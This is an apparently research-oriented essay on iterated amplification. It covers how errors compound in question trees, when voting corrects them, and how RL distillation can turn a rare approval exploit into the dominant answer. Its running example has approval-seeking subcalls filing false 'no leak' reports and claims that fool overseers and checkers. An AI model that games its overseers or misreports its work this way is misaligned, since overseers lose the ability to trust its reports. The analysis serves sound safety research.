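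The point was about the parts of a network, but it also applies to question trees, where the subcalls are not independent because they are copies of one model. Suppose one judge asks which fields the error object in the ninth logging statement contains, and a subcall replies "code, message and context". Another judge asks whether "context" is a user field, and a subcall replies that it is an error field. Both replies are short and literally true, but neither mentions that "context" is where the program keeps its copy of the customer's request, including the card number. The two subcalls left this out without communicating, because each had learned that overseers approve of brief, literal answers.

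## How errors accumulate across the tree and when voting corrects them

The two subcalls both left out the customer's request because they were copies of one model. The simplest calculation of errors in a tree instead assumes that each call fails by chance, independently of the others. Under that assumption, splitting questions adds failures, but voting can remove them faster than splitting adds them. Voting does little to correct failures that all the copies share, and copies that seek the same overseer's approval have a reason to fail in the same places.

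### Independent failures

Suppose each call fails 1% of the time and any failure spoils the final answer. Ten calls all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, so they fail about 10% of the time. For the whole tree of 111 calls, the chance of failure is

1 − 0.99¹¹¹ ≈ 67%.

To bring that down to 1%, developers would need calls that fail only about once in 11,000 times.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states that, under the same assumptions, n independent subtasks make failure at most n times as likely. It separately considers a coordinator that sees every worker's output and detects a fixed share d of the errors. Each error then survives with probability 1 − d, so ten subtasks make failure at most 10(1 − d) times as likely. A parent call would have to catch 90% of its subcalls' errors so that splitting a task ten ways doesn't raise the failure rate.

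Some bad subanswers do no harm even if nobody catches them, because the parent doesn't need them or another subcall supplies the same fact. The harm also depends on what a failing call writes. Suppose that in the data-leak example it always writes "no leak" without looking, as the payment subcall did. That report is true for any module that doesn't leak. If the program has exactly one leak, only three calls can hide it: the one for that module, the one for log files and the top call. With a 1% failure rate, the root answer is then wrong about 3% of the time instead of 67%. If the program has several leaks, the root answer is wrong only if the tree misses all of them. Any of the 111 calls could raise a false alarm, but H can check an alarm by looking at the line it refers to.

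This makes careless clean reports look better than they are. If most of the programs used in training don't leak, a tree whose calls never trace anything will still be right most of the time, even though it will be wrong about every program that leaks.

### Voting by three agents

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification to offset the growth in failures. He modelled an unreliable agent as a random draw that gives the developers a well-behaved agent with probability 1 − ε and one that works against them with probability ε. The developers draw three agents, which discuss the question and then each propose an answer. Each agent approves as many of the three proposals as it likes, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

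The group can't be saved if two or three of the agents are bad, which happens with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 3ε².

More often, with probability about 3ε, there is one bad agent and two good ones. If the good agents always recognize a sound proposal, they outvote the bad agent, and the overall failure rate is about 3ε². If they can't tell sound proposals from bad ones at all, the system picks the bad one a third of the time, and the failure rate is back at ε. Christiano hoped that good agents would do at least slightly better than chance, since repeating the procedure could turn a small advantage into a large one.

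Now combine the best case with ten-way splitting. Voting on each subanswer cuts its failure rate from ε to 3ε², and a parent that relies on ten of them fails at a rate of about

10 × 3ε² = 30ε².

The failure rate after one round, 30ε², is lower than ε only if ε is below 1/30, or about 3.3%. A rate of 1% falls to 0.3% after one round and to about 0.03% after two, while a rate of 5% rises to 7.5% and keeps rising. Developers also have to apply voting before errors build up. If they apply it only to the combined answers, the rate becomes 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε², which is lower than ε only if ε is below about 0.33%.

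Christiano listed several conditions for the vote to work. Copies of an ordinary computer program can outvote a faulty copy because every correct run gives the same result, but many questions have more than one good answer. Suppose an agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't agree on a good answer, voting can't single out the bad one, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%. Agreement is harder still on tasks with several steps. If three agents vote and one agent's first move is chosen, the group is committed to that agent's plan, and the other two may be unable to continue it if that agent fails later.

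The agents also need roughly equal abilities. A bad agent that is much smarter than the two good ones can steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they won't notice. The agents also need time to criticize one another's proposals. This leaves them less time to work on the question, so voting makes the group more reliable but less capable.

Splitting has the reverse effect, so the two procedures have to add up to a net gain. Let Δ′ be the capability that a round of splitting adds, and R′ the factor by which it multiplies failures. Let Δ be the capability that voting costs, and R the factor by which it divides them. Developers come out ahead if

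Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

Splitting has to add more capability for each unit of reliability lost than voting removes for each unit of reliability restored. Christiano thought this quite plausible but not certain.

He also noticed that approval training already has some protection of this kind. If scores run from 0 to 1 and an overseer gives a meaningless score at random 1% of the time, the average score of any answer shifts by at most 0.01. A model that maximizes its average score will still avoid very bad answers. So approval training works well even when overseers make random mistakes, but averaging won't remove a mistake that an overseer makes every time about the same kind of answer.

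### When every copy fails on the same question

The classic result in favour of voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which Karge (2026) reviews in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*. Suppose voters choose between two options, each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently. The majority's accuracy then rises towards 100% as voters are added. Later versions allow differences in ability or limited correlation between voters.

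If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority worse. If an agent gets a question wrong 80% of the time, the majority of three votes will be wrong about 90% of the time. A low average failure rate can hide questions like this. Two models can each fail 1% of the time, one because it has a 1% chance of failing on any question, and the other because it always fails on one question in a hundred. Three votes cut the first model's failure rate to about 0.03% but leave the second model's at 1%.

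Approval-seeking copies look more like the second model. They are reliable on questions the overseer can check, but on other questions they will often expect the same wrong answer to score best. Three copies asked about the payment module could all propose a clean report and approve one another's proposals. If three copies instead try to trace the 14 statements and one overlooks the ninth, the other two will probably catch it.

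A simple illustration shows how few shared failures it takes to cancel the benefit of voting. Suppose a share c of all failures are common to every copy and the rest are independent. Voting removes most of the independent failures and none of the common ones. After one round of voting and ten-way splitting, the failure rate is about

10cε + 30(1 − c)²ε².

When ε is small, the second term hardly matters and each round multiplies the failure rate by about 10c, so failures grow once c exceeds 10%. The table starts from a failure rate of 1%.

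| Share of failures common to all copies (c) | Failure rate after one round |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 0.77% |
| 10% | 1.24% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.1% |

These figures are invented to show the mechanism, and nobody has measured c for approval-seeking copies in a question tree. Holding c fixed from round to round also overstates how much voting helps. In the 5% row, voting leaves common failures on 0.05% of subquestions and independent failures on about 0.03%, so nearly two-thirds of the remaining failures are common. If the next model's copies share those failures too, the next round starts with a c of about 65%. How frequent the failures become depends on how distillation affects them.

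Letting unsure copies abstain could help with honest mistakes. In Karge's model, agents learn how reliable they are from whether their past answers were correct, and they vote only when they are confident enough. A subcall in approval training instead finds out how its past answers scored, so it would learn to abstain where its answers score badly and to vote confidently where a wrong answer scores well.

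### How much models' errors overlap

Developers could try to lower c by voting with different models instead of copies of one, but different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When models graded other models, they overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

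A standard formula converts such overlap into a number of independent votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

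*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, with a panel of ten equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. That limit applies even when all ten agree. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

Shared errors also make voting less effective in practice. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes models that decided how prediction-market questions had turned out. Combining their answers added about one percentage point of accuracy, compared with about nine if their errors had been independent. The models often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

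In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the vote often discarded a correct answer. A tree could sometimes do better by investigating disagreements than by counting votes. If one copy out of 15 says that line 9 logs a card number, H can check the file. This works only if at least one copy dissents and H can verify its claim.

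These studies did not train the models to win the judges' approval, so the results describe errors that arise without that pressure. The studies also mostly involve different models, while amplification uses many copies of one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that repeated samples from one model tend to repeat its errors, which limits the accuracy of their majority answer. How much the samples agree can still be a good guide to whether that answer is correct. But if every copy has learned that a clean report scores well, the copies will agree about the payment module too, and their agreement will reassure H.

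### Asking again until the checkers approve

Developers could generate one answer at a time instead of choosing among three, have a group of checkers vote on it, and generate a new one whenever too few approve. Watts and Sokol tested this with six checkers, requiring at least four approvals, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026).

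In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. Without checkers, the model ended with a wrong answer 62% of the time. With checkers, the rate among accepted answers fell to 15.6%, at about 6.6 times the cost. In the second test, a customer-service chatbot had to keep a password secret from someone trying to extract it, and checkers cut failures from 22% to 3.2%. Both tests used old, weak models, and the checkers were about as capable as the model they checked. The checkers still removed most of the failures because they approved good answers far more often than bad ones (73% against 21% in the first test, and 95% against 18% in the second).

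Those are averages. Bad answers that are approved more often than others survive more of the checks, so they make up a growing share of the bad answers that get through. Watts and Sokol prove that developers can make the failure rate as low as they like if some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible answers is enormous.

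This example uses the checkers from the first test, plus an invented exploit, to show what happens when the condition fails. Suppose 38% of generated answers are good, and each checker approves these 73% of the time. Another 60% are ordinary mistakes, which each checker approves 21% of the time. The remaining 2% are wrong answers that exploit a blind spot, and each checker approves these 95% of the time. The table shows what gets through if every checker has to approve.

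| Checkers who must all approve | Accepted answers that are ordinary mistakes | Accepted answers that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2% |
| 1 | 29% | 5% |
| 3 | 3% | 10% |
| 6 | under 0.1% | 20% |
| 12 | almost none | 56% |
| 20 | almost none | 91% |

Three checkers cut the total failure rate from 62% to about 13%. Adding more than three makes the system worse, because the first three have already removed nearly all the ordinary mistakes and each additional checker rejects a larger share of the good answers than of the exploits. Developers who tested the system only on ordinary mistakes would see steady improvement up to 20 checkers.

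The table also assumes that the generator finds an exploit by chance only 2% of the time. An approval-seeking subcall with information about the checkers' blind spot might produce the exploit on the first attempt, and the checkers would accept it.

### A tree of summaries trained on approval

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment with approval training in a real tree. The researchers, who included Christiano, worked at OpenAI and used GPT-3, which is very weak by today's standards. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. Most trees had four levels.

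The researchers first trained the model to imitate summaries that people had written, then trained it further with RLHF, using people's comparisons between pairs of its summaries. Each summary was its own episode, and no reward passed to the summaries above or below it, so each subcall sought approval of its own answer.

People rated the summaries of whole books clearly lower than the summaries at any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. For example, in one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The model also often confused characters. Over 5% of its summaries received six points out of seven, but on average they were much worse than those people wrote.

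The scoring method let such errors through. People judged each summary only against the text that the model had received, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. If one of those wrongly reported a marriage proposal, a higher summary counted as accurate if it repeated the mistake and would have counted as inaccurate if it corrected it. Wu and colleagues thought it might have helped to let people consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but they didn't do so because their models could read only short texts and it would have complicated the work. In the data-leak example, the equivalent is an overseer who scores the conclusion about log files using the ten module reports without opening any of the modules.

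Errors at the bottom also made the scores higher up less reliable. People agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Training on the full tree did no better than training only on the first few passages and the summary that combined them. The last full-tree version of the largest model was worse than the one before it, and the researchers couldn't explain why or rule out a bug.

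The experiment had no voting, and it didn't separate ordinary mistakes from mistakes that training had rewarded. Confusing two characters is probably an ordinary mistake. But Wu and colleagues also noticed that reinforcement learning made the summaries less varied, and at one point the model strongly favoured summaries that began with someone who "reflects". That habit was harmless, but it illustrates how approval training can give all 200 calls at the bottom of a tree the same quirk. If a shared quirk hid errors, no vote among those calls would correct it.

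### A million steps without an error

Voting works very well for honest mistakes on small, well-defined steps. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or just over a million, and a single wrong move ruins it.

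Each move went to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model. The call received the current position, the previous move and a strategy that works for the whole puzzle. The system kept sampling answers for each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The researchers set the required lead at k = 3. If each call is wrong once in 1,000 times, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion times, so the chance that any of the million moves goes wrong is about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of getting every move right would be effectively zero. The required lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so far longer tasks wouldn't need many more calls per step.

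This result is strong evidence that errors don't have to overwhelm a large tree. Meyerson and colleagues also confirm the point about voting early, because the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves each call had to make before a vote. But the puzzle is easier than amplification in several ways. Each step has one correct move, so good answers always agree. The researchers supplied the method and the division into steps. And nobody trained the calls to win votes, so their errors weren't aimed at winning them.

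The method also works only if the correct answer is more likely than any wrong one. Suppose a copy asked about the payment module has a 20% chance of tracing the card number and otherwise writes the clean report. By the formula, the correct answer then has a 1.5% chance of winning the vote, so voting makes a likely mistake nearly certain.

Even in this puzzle, some errors were shared. If every step had been equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues reduced it by discarding any answer that was too long or broke the required format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting. A similar filter wouldn't catch the payment report, because approval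 training rewards reports for being short, clear and well formatted.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites the result as support for a theory in which splitting tasks and checking each piece can keep errors in large networks close to zero. The theory covers messages that can go missing but not messages that are persuasive and confidently wrong, so it does not apply to general debate between models or to the clean report.

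### Errors that spread between agents

Developers now often give a task to several model-based agents that pass work to one another. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organizing such agents across 260 combinations of model, task and organization. It reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents whose work was checked by a coordinator.

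Using these figures as the n in the tree arithmetic would be a mistake, because independent failures among n agents can make failure at most n times as likely, and these systems had no more than four agents. The larger figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, single agents failed 53.4% of the time on average, and groups of independent agents failed 63.0% of the time.

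The independent agents also could not correct one another, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the systems, such as efficiency, their measure of error amplification no longer predicted success. Whether splitting the work helped or hurt depended mainly on the task. With a coordinator, success on financial analysis was 81% higher than with a single agent, because agents could study separate sources in parallel. On a planning task where each step depended on the one before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. The study supports having a parent that checks its subcalls, but it provides little evidence about approval-seeking, because none of the agents had trained against the coordinator.

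*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a test closer to the case of a misleading subanswer. The researchers gave the first agent in a system a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, and tracked how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six systems tested, every agent eventually relied on it. Some of these systems had agents whose job was to review the others' work.

The test shows how easily a false statement can spread when it looks like background information, but not how often agents would produce one themselves, because the researchers planted the falsehood. The claim that a framework strips user data from error objects could spread in the same way if one module report mentions it and the calls above pass it on. A reviewer who reads only the other agents' messages will see the claim repeated throughout them and find nothing that contradicts it.

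## Whether distillation amplifies approval-hacking

A false claim that spreads through one question tree misleads the overseer about one question. Distillation can make the mistake last, because developers train the next model on what the tree produced or approved. If that model learns by copying, it will repeat an exploit about as often as the exploit appeared in the training data, but reinforcement learning can turn a very rare exploit into the usual answer.

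### What training does to a rare exploit

Suppose one module report in 10,000 falsely claims that the program's framework strips user data from error objects. H believes the claim and stops asking about error objects.

A model that copies these reports perfectly will also make the claim once in 10,000 reports. Real models copy less exactly, and if the developers always use the model's most probable answer, the claim may disappear. Copying doesn't make the model repeat the claim more often because it convinced H. Under imitation, an exploit becomes more common mainly because questions are split into subquestions. Any of several subanswers could have misled the parent, and the next model learns to copy the parent's answer.

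Reinforcement learning does give the claim extra weight. Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, the standard form of RLHF maximizes

average score − β × D(new model, starting model),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty.

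To see what this does to an exploit, suppose that the model gives only two kinds of answer, exploits and honest answers. Let p₀ be the exploit's starting frequency, p its frequency after training, and Δ its advantage in approval, meaning how much higher it scores than an honest answer. Apart from a constant, training then maximizes

pΔ − β[p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

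p/(1 − p) = exp(Δ/β) × p₀/(1 − p₀).

So training multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(Δ/β). The table shows the result for an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 and scores 0.1 higher than honest answers on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Penalty β | Factor applied to the odds | Frequency after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 69% |
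| 0.005 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

Halving the penalty from 0.02 to 0.01 turns the exploit from a nuisance into the most common answer. Developers can't easily tell in advance whether their penalty is low enough for this to happen, because the threshold depends on Δ, which they don't know for an exploit they haven't found.

Making an exploit rarer before training starts helps only modestly. The exploit makes up more than half of all answers when its advantage Δ exceeds roughly β ln(1/p₀). At β = 0.02, that threshold is 0.18 for an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 answers and 0.28 for one that starts at 1 in a million, so an exploit 100 times rarer needs an advantage only 1.5 times as large.

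The penalty also holds back unusually good answers as much as exploits. If a careful way of tracing error objects appears in 1 in 10,000 reports before training and scores 0.1 higher than ordinary reports, training multiplies its odds by the same factor as for an exploit with that advantage. A β large enough to keep out exploits will also keep out many of the improvements that made approval training attractive.

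On the other hand, reinforcement learning suppresses exploits that the overseer recognizes. If H scores the false claim 0.1 below an honest report, training at β = 0.02 reduces its frequency from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1.5 million. An imitator would keep making the claim at the old rate until someone removed it from the training data. The safer method for a given exploit therefore depends on whether the overseer scores it above or below an honest answer.

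The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion. A short run may never sample the exploit, in which case training can't reinforce it. Training also shifts probability towards better honest answers, so in practice the exploit competes with the best honest answers that the model gives reasonably often.

### When the overseer's mistakes average out

Christiano argued that an overseer who fails 1% of the time shifts the reward by only 0.01, which gave him a reason to expect reinforcement learning to be fairly safe here. He thought imitation lacked this protection, because a copy keeps the failure rate of whatever it copies.

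The argument is sound if the failures are random. Suppose a good report deserves 0.9, a careless one deserves 0.1, and in 1% of cases the overseer gives a meaningless score that averages 0.5. The good report then scores 0.896 on average and the careless one 0.104. The gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.792, and at β = 0.02 training still practically eliminates careless reports.

Now suppose the overseer always gives full marks to a careless report containing the false claim about the framework, and never fails at random. That report's average score is 1.0, which is 0.9 too high and 0.1 above the good report's average. The failure no longer averages out, because the answer itself triggers it.

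Before training, the first overseer scores 1% of reports wrongly and the second only 0.01%, because only one report in 10,000 contains the claim. After training at β = 0.01, the second overseer scores 69% of reports wrongly. An overseer's error rate on the current model's answers is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once a model has trained against it.

Many real exploits fall between these extremes, since they raise the chance of a mistake without making it certain. If the overseer misses the false claim with probability f, and gives the report 1.0 when it misses the claim and 0.1 when it catches it, the average score is

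0.1 + 0.9f.

This exceeds the good report's 0.9 only if f is above 89%, so the claim doesn't pay off if the overseer catches it one time in five. If a caught report still scores 0.7, because the overseer treats the claim as an innocent slip, the overseer has to catch it more than a third of the time to make it a losing strategy. Christiano's argument therefore offers some protection against exploits that an overseer sometimes recognizes, as long as a caught report scores low enough, but none against a claim that fools the overseer every time.

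Christiano added the qualification that real training doesn't find the highest-scoring behaviour exactly, so a model may still have some chance of making a bad decision even if the reward clearly discourages it. Amplification could then multiply that chance, and approval training might still need voting.

### The next round

The distilled model starts the next round. Developers can continue training from it or go back to the original model and train that on the new overseer's scores. The table assumes that β is 0.02 and that the exploit's advantage stays at 0.1. It leaves out the effect of splitting.

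| Round | Copying | Reinforcement learning, restarted from the original model | Reinforcement learning, continued from the latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.5% | 99.7% |

When developers continue from the latest model, each round penalizes only the distance from the model it started from. The odds of approval-hacking therefore grow by a factor of 148 each round, and three rounds with a moderate penalty raise them as much as one round with a penalty a third as large. Restarting each round from the original model prevents this, but discards any useful behaviour that earlier rounds reinforced.

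Restarting doesn't reset the overseer, however, because in amplification the latest model also helps H judge. In round two, H might read the claim about the framework and ask a helper whether it is true. If the helper confirms it, H may give the report a higher score than before. If this raises the exploit's advantage from 0.1 to 0.2, training at β = 0.02 would raise the exploit's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 69% in a single round, even starting from the original model.

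Helpers are more likely to confirm the claim if it has already spread widely. Suppose that helpers endorse the claim as often as they make it, and that H asks three of them independently. If the claim appears in 1.5% of answers, all three will endorse it about three times in a million. If it appears in 69% of answers, they will all endorse it about a third of the time. On these assumptions, an exploit has to become common before helpers' endorsements can protect it, which gives developers a reason to keep the first few rounds short and examine their outputs closely.

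That reassurance may not hold for approval-seeking helpers. A model might rarely generate the claim itself but still accept the claim whenever it reads it, because agreeing with confident, technical sentences has scored well. The helper's reply to a question like "Is this report sound?" depends on how past overseers scored replies to similar questions, and may depend little on what the helper would write in its own reports.

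Two features of distillation make the problem harder to find later. Christiano and colleagues explain that the new model doesn't keep the division into subquestions, and that it may learn to solve the whole problem in a completely different way. This flexibility makes the model faster and perhaps better. But if the tree concluded that a program was safe because of the false claim, the next model may give the same conclusion without mentioning the framework, which leaves H with no claim to question.

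The second feature is H′, the model that stands in for H. Christiano and colleagues update H′ throughout training because M's subanswers keep changing and H′ has to predict how H would respond to them. If H has accepted the claim, H′ learns to accept it too. Developers who later explain the mistake to H would also have to correct H′ and any model they trained on its output.

### Attacks that training assembles step by step

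The exploit so far has been a complete sentence from the start, but training could also build one gradually. The payment subcall might first stop listing which lines it traced, because shorter reports score slightly higher. It might then add a count of the logging statements, because overseers check counts. Some rounds later it might add the claim about the framework, because overseers have begun to ask a question that the claim answers. Five such changes, each gaining 0.02, would give the final report the same 0.1 advantage without anyone, including the model, having planned it.

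Wei Dai raised this problem in a discussion of one of Christiano's essays. Christiano had hoped that an overseer could defend itself by watching the agent think, since it would see which line of attack the agent chose and could concentrate on that one. Wei Dai replied that the pressure on the overseer might come from the training process instead. Training could select a thought for its high reward because the thought happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, even though the agent is thinking about something unrelated and its reasoning contains no sign of an attack.

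Hubinger's main answer was to inspect the training history. Suppose an attack needs at least r training steps to develop. An amplified version of the model from before those steps could check every version since then for an attack in progress and have the developers retrain from just before it began. Wei Dai found it odd that a slower attack, which should be easier to stop, would require a longer inspection. Hubinger replied that the inspector could use binary search, testing a version in the middle and narrowing down to the last one that passed. With 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten tests.

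But binary search works only if the inspector can tell which models contain the attack. The overseer approved each change to the payment report when it appeared, so an inspector with the same blind spot will pass all 1,000 versions. Retraining from an earlier version also achieves little unless the scoring changes, since the same overseer would reward the same steps again.

Hubinger replied that the inspector doesn't have to be right about every model, because if it is unsure whether a model is acceptable, developers can train that model to be more transparent. He added that many natural attacks rely on something the model knows and the overseer doesn't, and informed oversight is supposed to close that gap. Wei Dai objected that a convincing argument would have to rule out every class of attack, not just one. Hubinger agreed. He called the question of what the inspector should look for very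 open, but was optimistic that researchers could answer it once they better understood what a transparent model looks like.

They also disagreed about how capable the training process is. Hubinger expected it to be much less intelligent than the model and to change the model slowly and smoothly, so that some earlier version, once amplified, could always oversee the current one. Wei Dai answered that a simple process with enough computing power can still find attacks the model would never think of. In early rounds, the model and the overseer are both weak, so even a moderately good training process could outdo them. Hubinger would rely on people with good interpretability tools at that stage. Wei Dai also doubted that future training methods would necessarily be smooth, since people sometimes see where a gradual improvement is heading and jump straight there.

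The smoothness assumption seems reasonable for current methods, but a habit can grow smoothly and still escape notice for a long time. Someone who reads 300 sampled reports from each version has a 95% chance of seeing a habit that appears in 1% of reports, but only a 3% chance of seeing one that appears in 1 in 10,000.

Hubinger also suggested using oversight as a constraint. In his usual set-up, the inspector's verdict on the model's inner workings would enter training as a penalty, which a model could offset by scoring well elsewhere. With a constraint, the model has to pass inspection before its score counts. Wei Dai asked where the reward would then come from, and it turned out they had been discussing different schemes. Hubinger assumed that the model learned its answers by copying the amplified system, so that only the inspection could be gamed. Wei Dai was worried about Christiano's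 and Ought's plan to train the answers by reinforcement learning as well. A constraint on transparency doesn't fix flaws in how the overseer scores those answers.

Hubinger largely accepted this, and said he was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. He still thought a separate inspection could help with approval training. A model that scores well may be tricking the amplified human into liking its answers, and an inspection that shows the model to be transparent could rule this out. Even so, he didn't favour a constraint in practice. He expected transparency to be difficult enough that training should push steadily towards it, and he thought a model could develop aims that benefit from gaming the overseer even if training didn't reward this.

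Inspecting the model, like reading its reasoning, would be less effective against a subcall that sincerely follows a rule learned from high scores. An inspector would see that the model believes error objects are safe, but would have to find out independently that they aren't.

A commenter on Hubinger's overview of safety proposals raised another difficulty with having an older model inspect a newer one. If the newer model has realized that its goals differ from its developers' and has decided to hide this, the older one might reach the same conclusion while examining it, and hide it too. An approval-seeking inspector will report whatever it expects the developers to approve of, even without reaching that conclusion.

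### The 2018 amplification experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested whether amplification could learn anything at all without an outside source of correct answers. They used five small computational tasks:

- applying a rearrangement of 64 items up to 64 times
- working out a variable's value after 64 assignments
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links
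- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

A hand-written program replaced H. It split each question and combined the subanswers, and the new model learned to reproduce the result through supervised learning.

The method worked on all five tasks. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Early subanswers were useless, but their errors didn't stop the model from learning. This is good evidence that training can be stable when the model helps produce its own targets.

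The experiment couldn't show whether an exploit would take over, because no exploit could succeed in it. Persuasive wording has no effect on a program with fixed rules, and nothing rewarded a high score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged most of the gaps. They hadn't tested whether people can break realistic questions into parts, they hadn't used tasks that no program can answer, and they left training on a learned reward to future work.

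They also started with training questions broad enough to include every subquestion that came up. In a realistic system, developers would have to build such a set themselves. For approval training, the set would need to include the questions that overseers ask their helpers, and each answer would need a trustworthy score.

### Repeated training against a learned judge

Chatbot developers already repeat a simpler cycle. After a round of RLHF, they collect new preferences on the chatbot's latest answers, retrain the reward model and train the chatbot again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies whether this removes exploits or only replaces them.

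"Overoptimization" here means that the model's score keeps rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized model scores well on new examples too, but the score no longer reflects what users want. Developers would therefore not detect overoptimization by testing a distilled model on new questions if the same overseer graded the answers.

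Wolf and colleagues replaced human raters with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and treated its preferences as the truth. The reward models they trained to predict those preferences had only 70 million or 160 million parameters, so they made plenty of errors that a chatbot could exploit. They trained a 410-million-parameter chatbot for 6,000 steps in each of four rounds.

Repetition helped considerably. In the first round, chatbots that moved far from their starting point collapsed, and the large model gave their answers negative scores. In the fourth round, scores stayed positive at that distance with a restart each round. The best approach was to train each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well, although larger reward models narrowed the difference. Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and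 every approach still showed some over-optimization after four.

The starting point mattered in the same way as in the simple calculation. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest model, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average true score didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the model's answers, which leaves later training little to select from. Starting each round from a blend of older and newer models led to steady improvement, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

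The penalty β was only 0.0001. At that value, even a score difference of 0.01 would multiply the odds of an exploit by exp(100) if training ran to completion, so the limited number of steps probably restrained the chatbot more than the penalty did. The models were also very small, and larger ones may find different exploits.

This is the most encouraging evidence on repeated training, but it depends on a large reward model that never changed and that the chatbot couldn't influence. Amplification has no equivalent. Whenever the chatbot exploited a smaller reward model, the next batch of preferences exposed the mistake, and the next reward model learned from it. Some researchers conclude that exploits in ordinary RLHF are mainly a problem of collecting enough corrections. In amplification, the corrections come from H with help from the latest model. If the helpers confirm the false claim about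 the framework, the new preferences will favour it, and collecting more of them will only reinforce the mistake in the next reward model.

Wang and colleagues are more pessimistic about this cycle, arguing that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. When a model replaces the human raters, the reward reflects that model's estimate of what people want, along with its blind spots and biases, and the model in training can learn to cater to them. This view may conflict less with that of Wolf and colleagues than it appears to, because repetition should help when something outside the cycle can correct the evaluator, and should help much less when the evaluator learns mostly from the models it evaluates. Either case could apply to approval-based amplification, depending on how often H checks an answer against the program itself.

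### Traits that spread beyond the copied answers

A model trained to imitate another may pick up more than the answers it copies. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to adopt a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then had it produce unrelated material, such as continuations of number sequences. They trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the trait, showing it both when asked for its favourite animal and by beginning replies with words like "Purrfect!"

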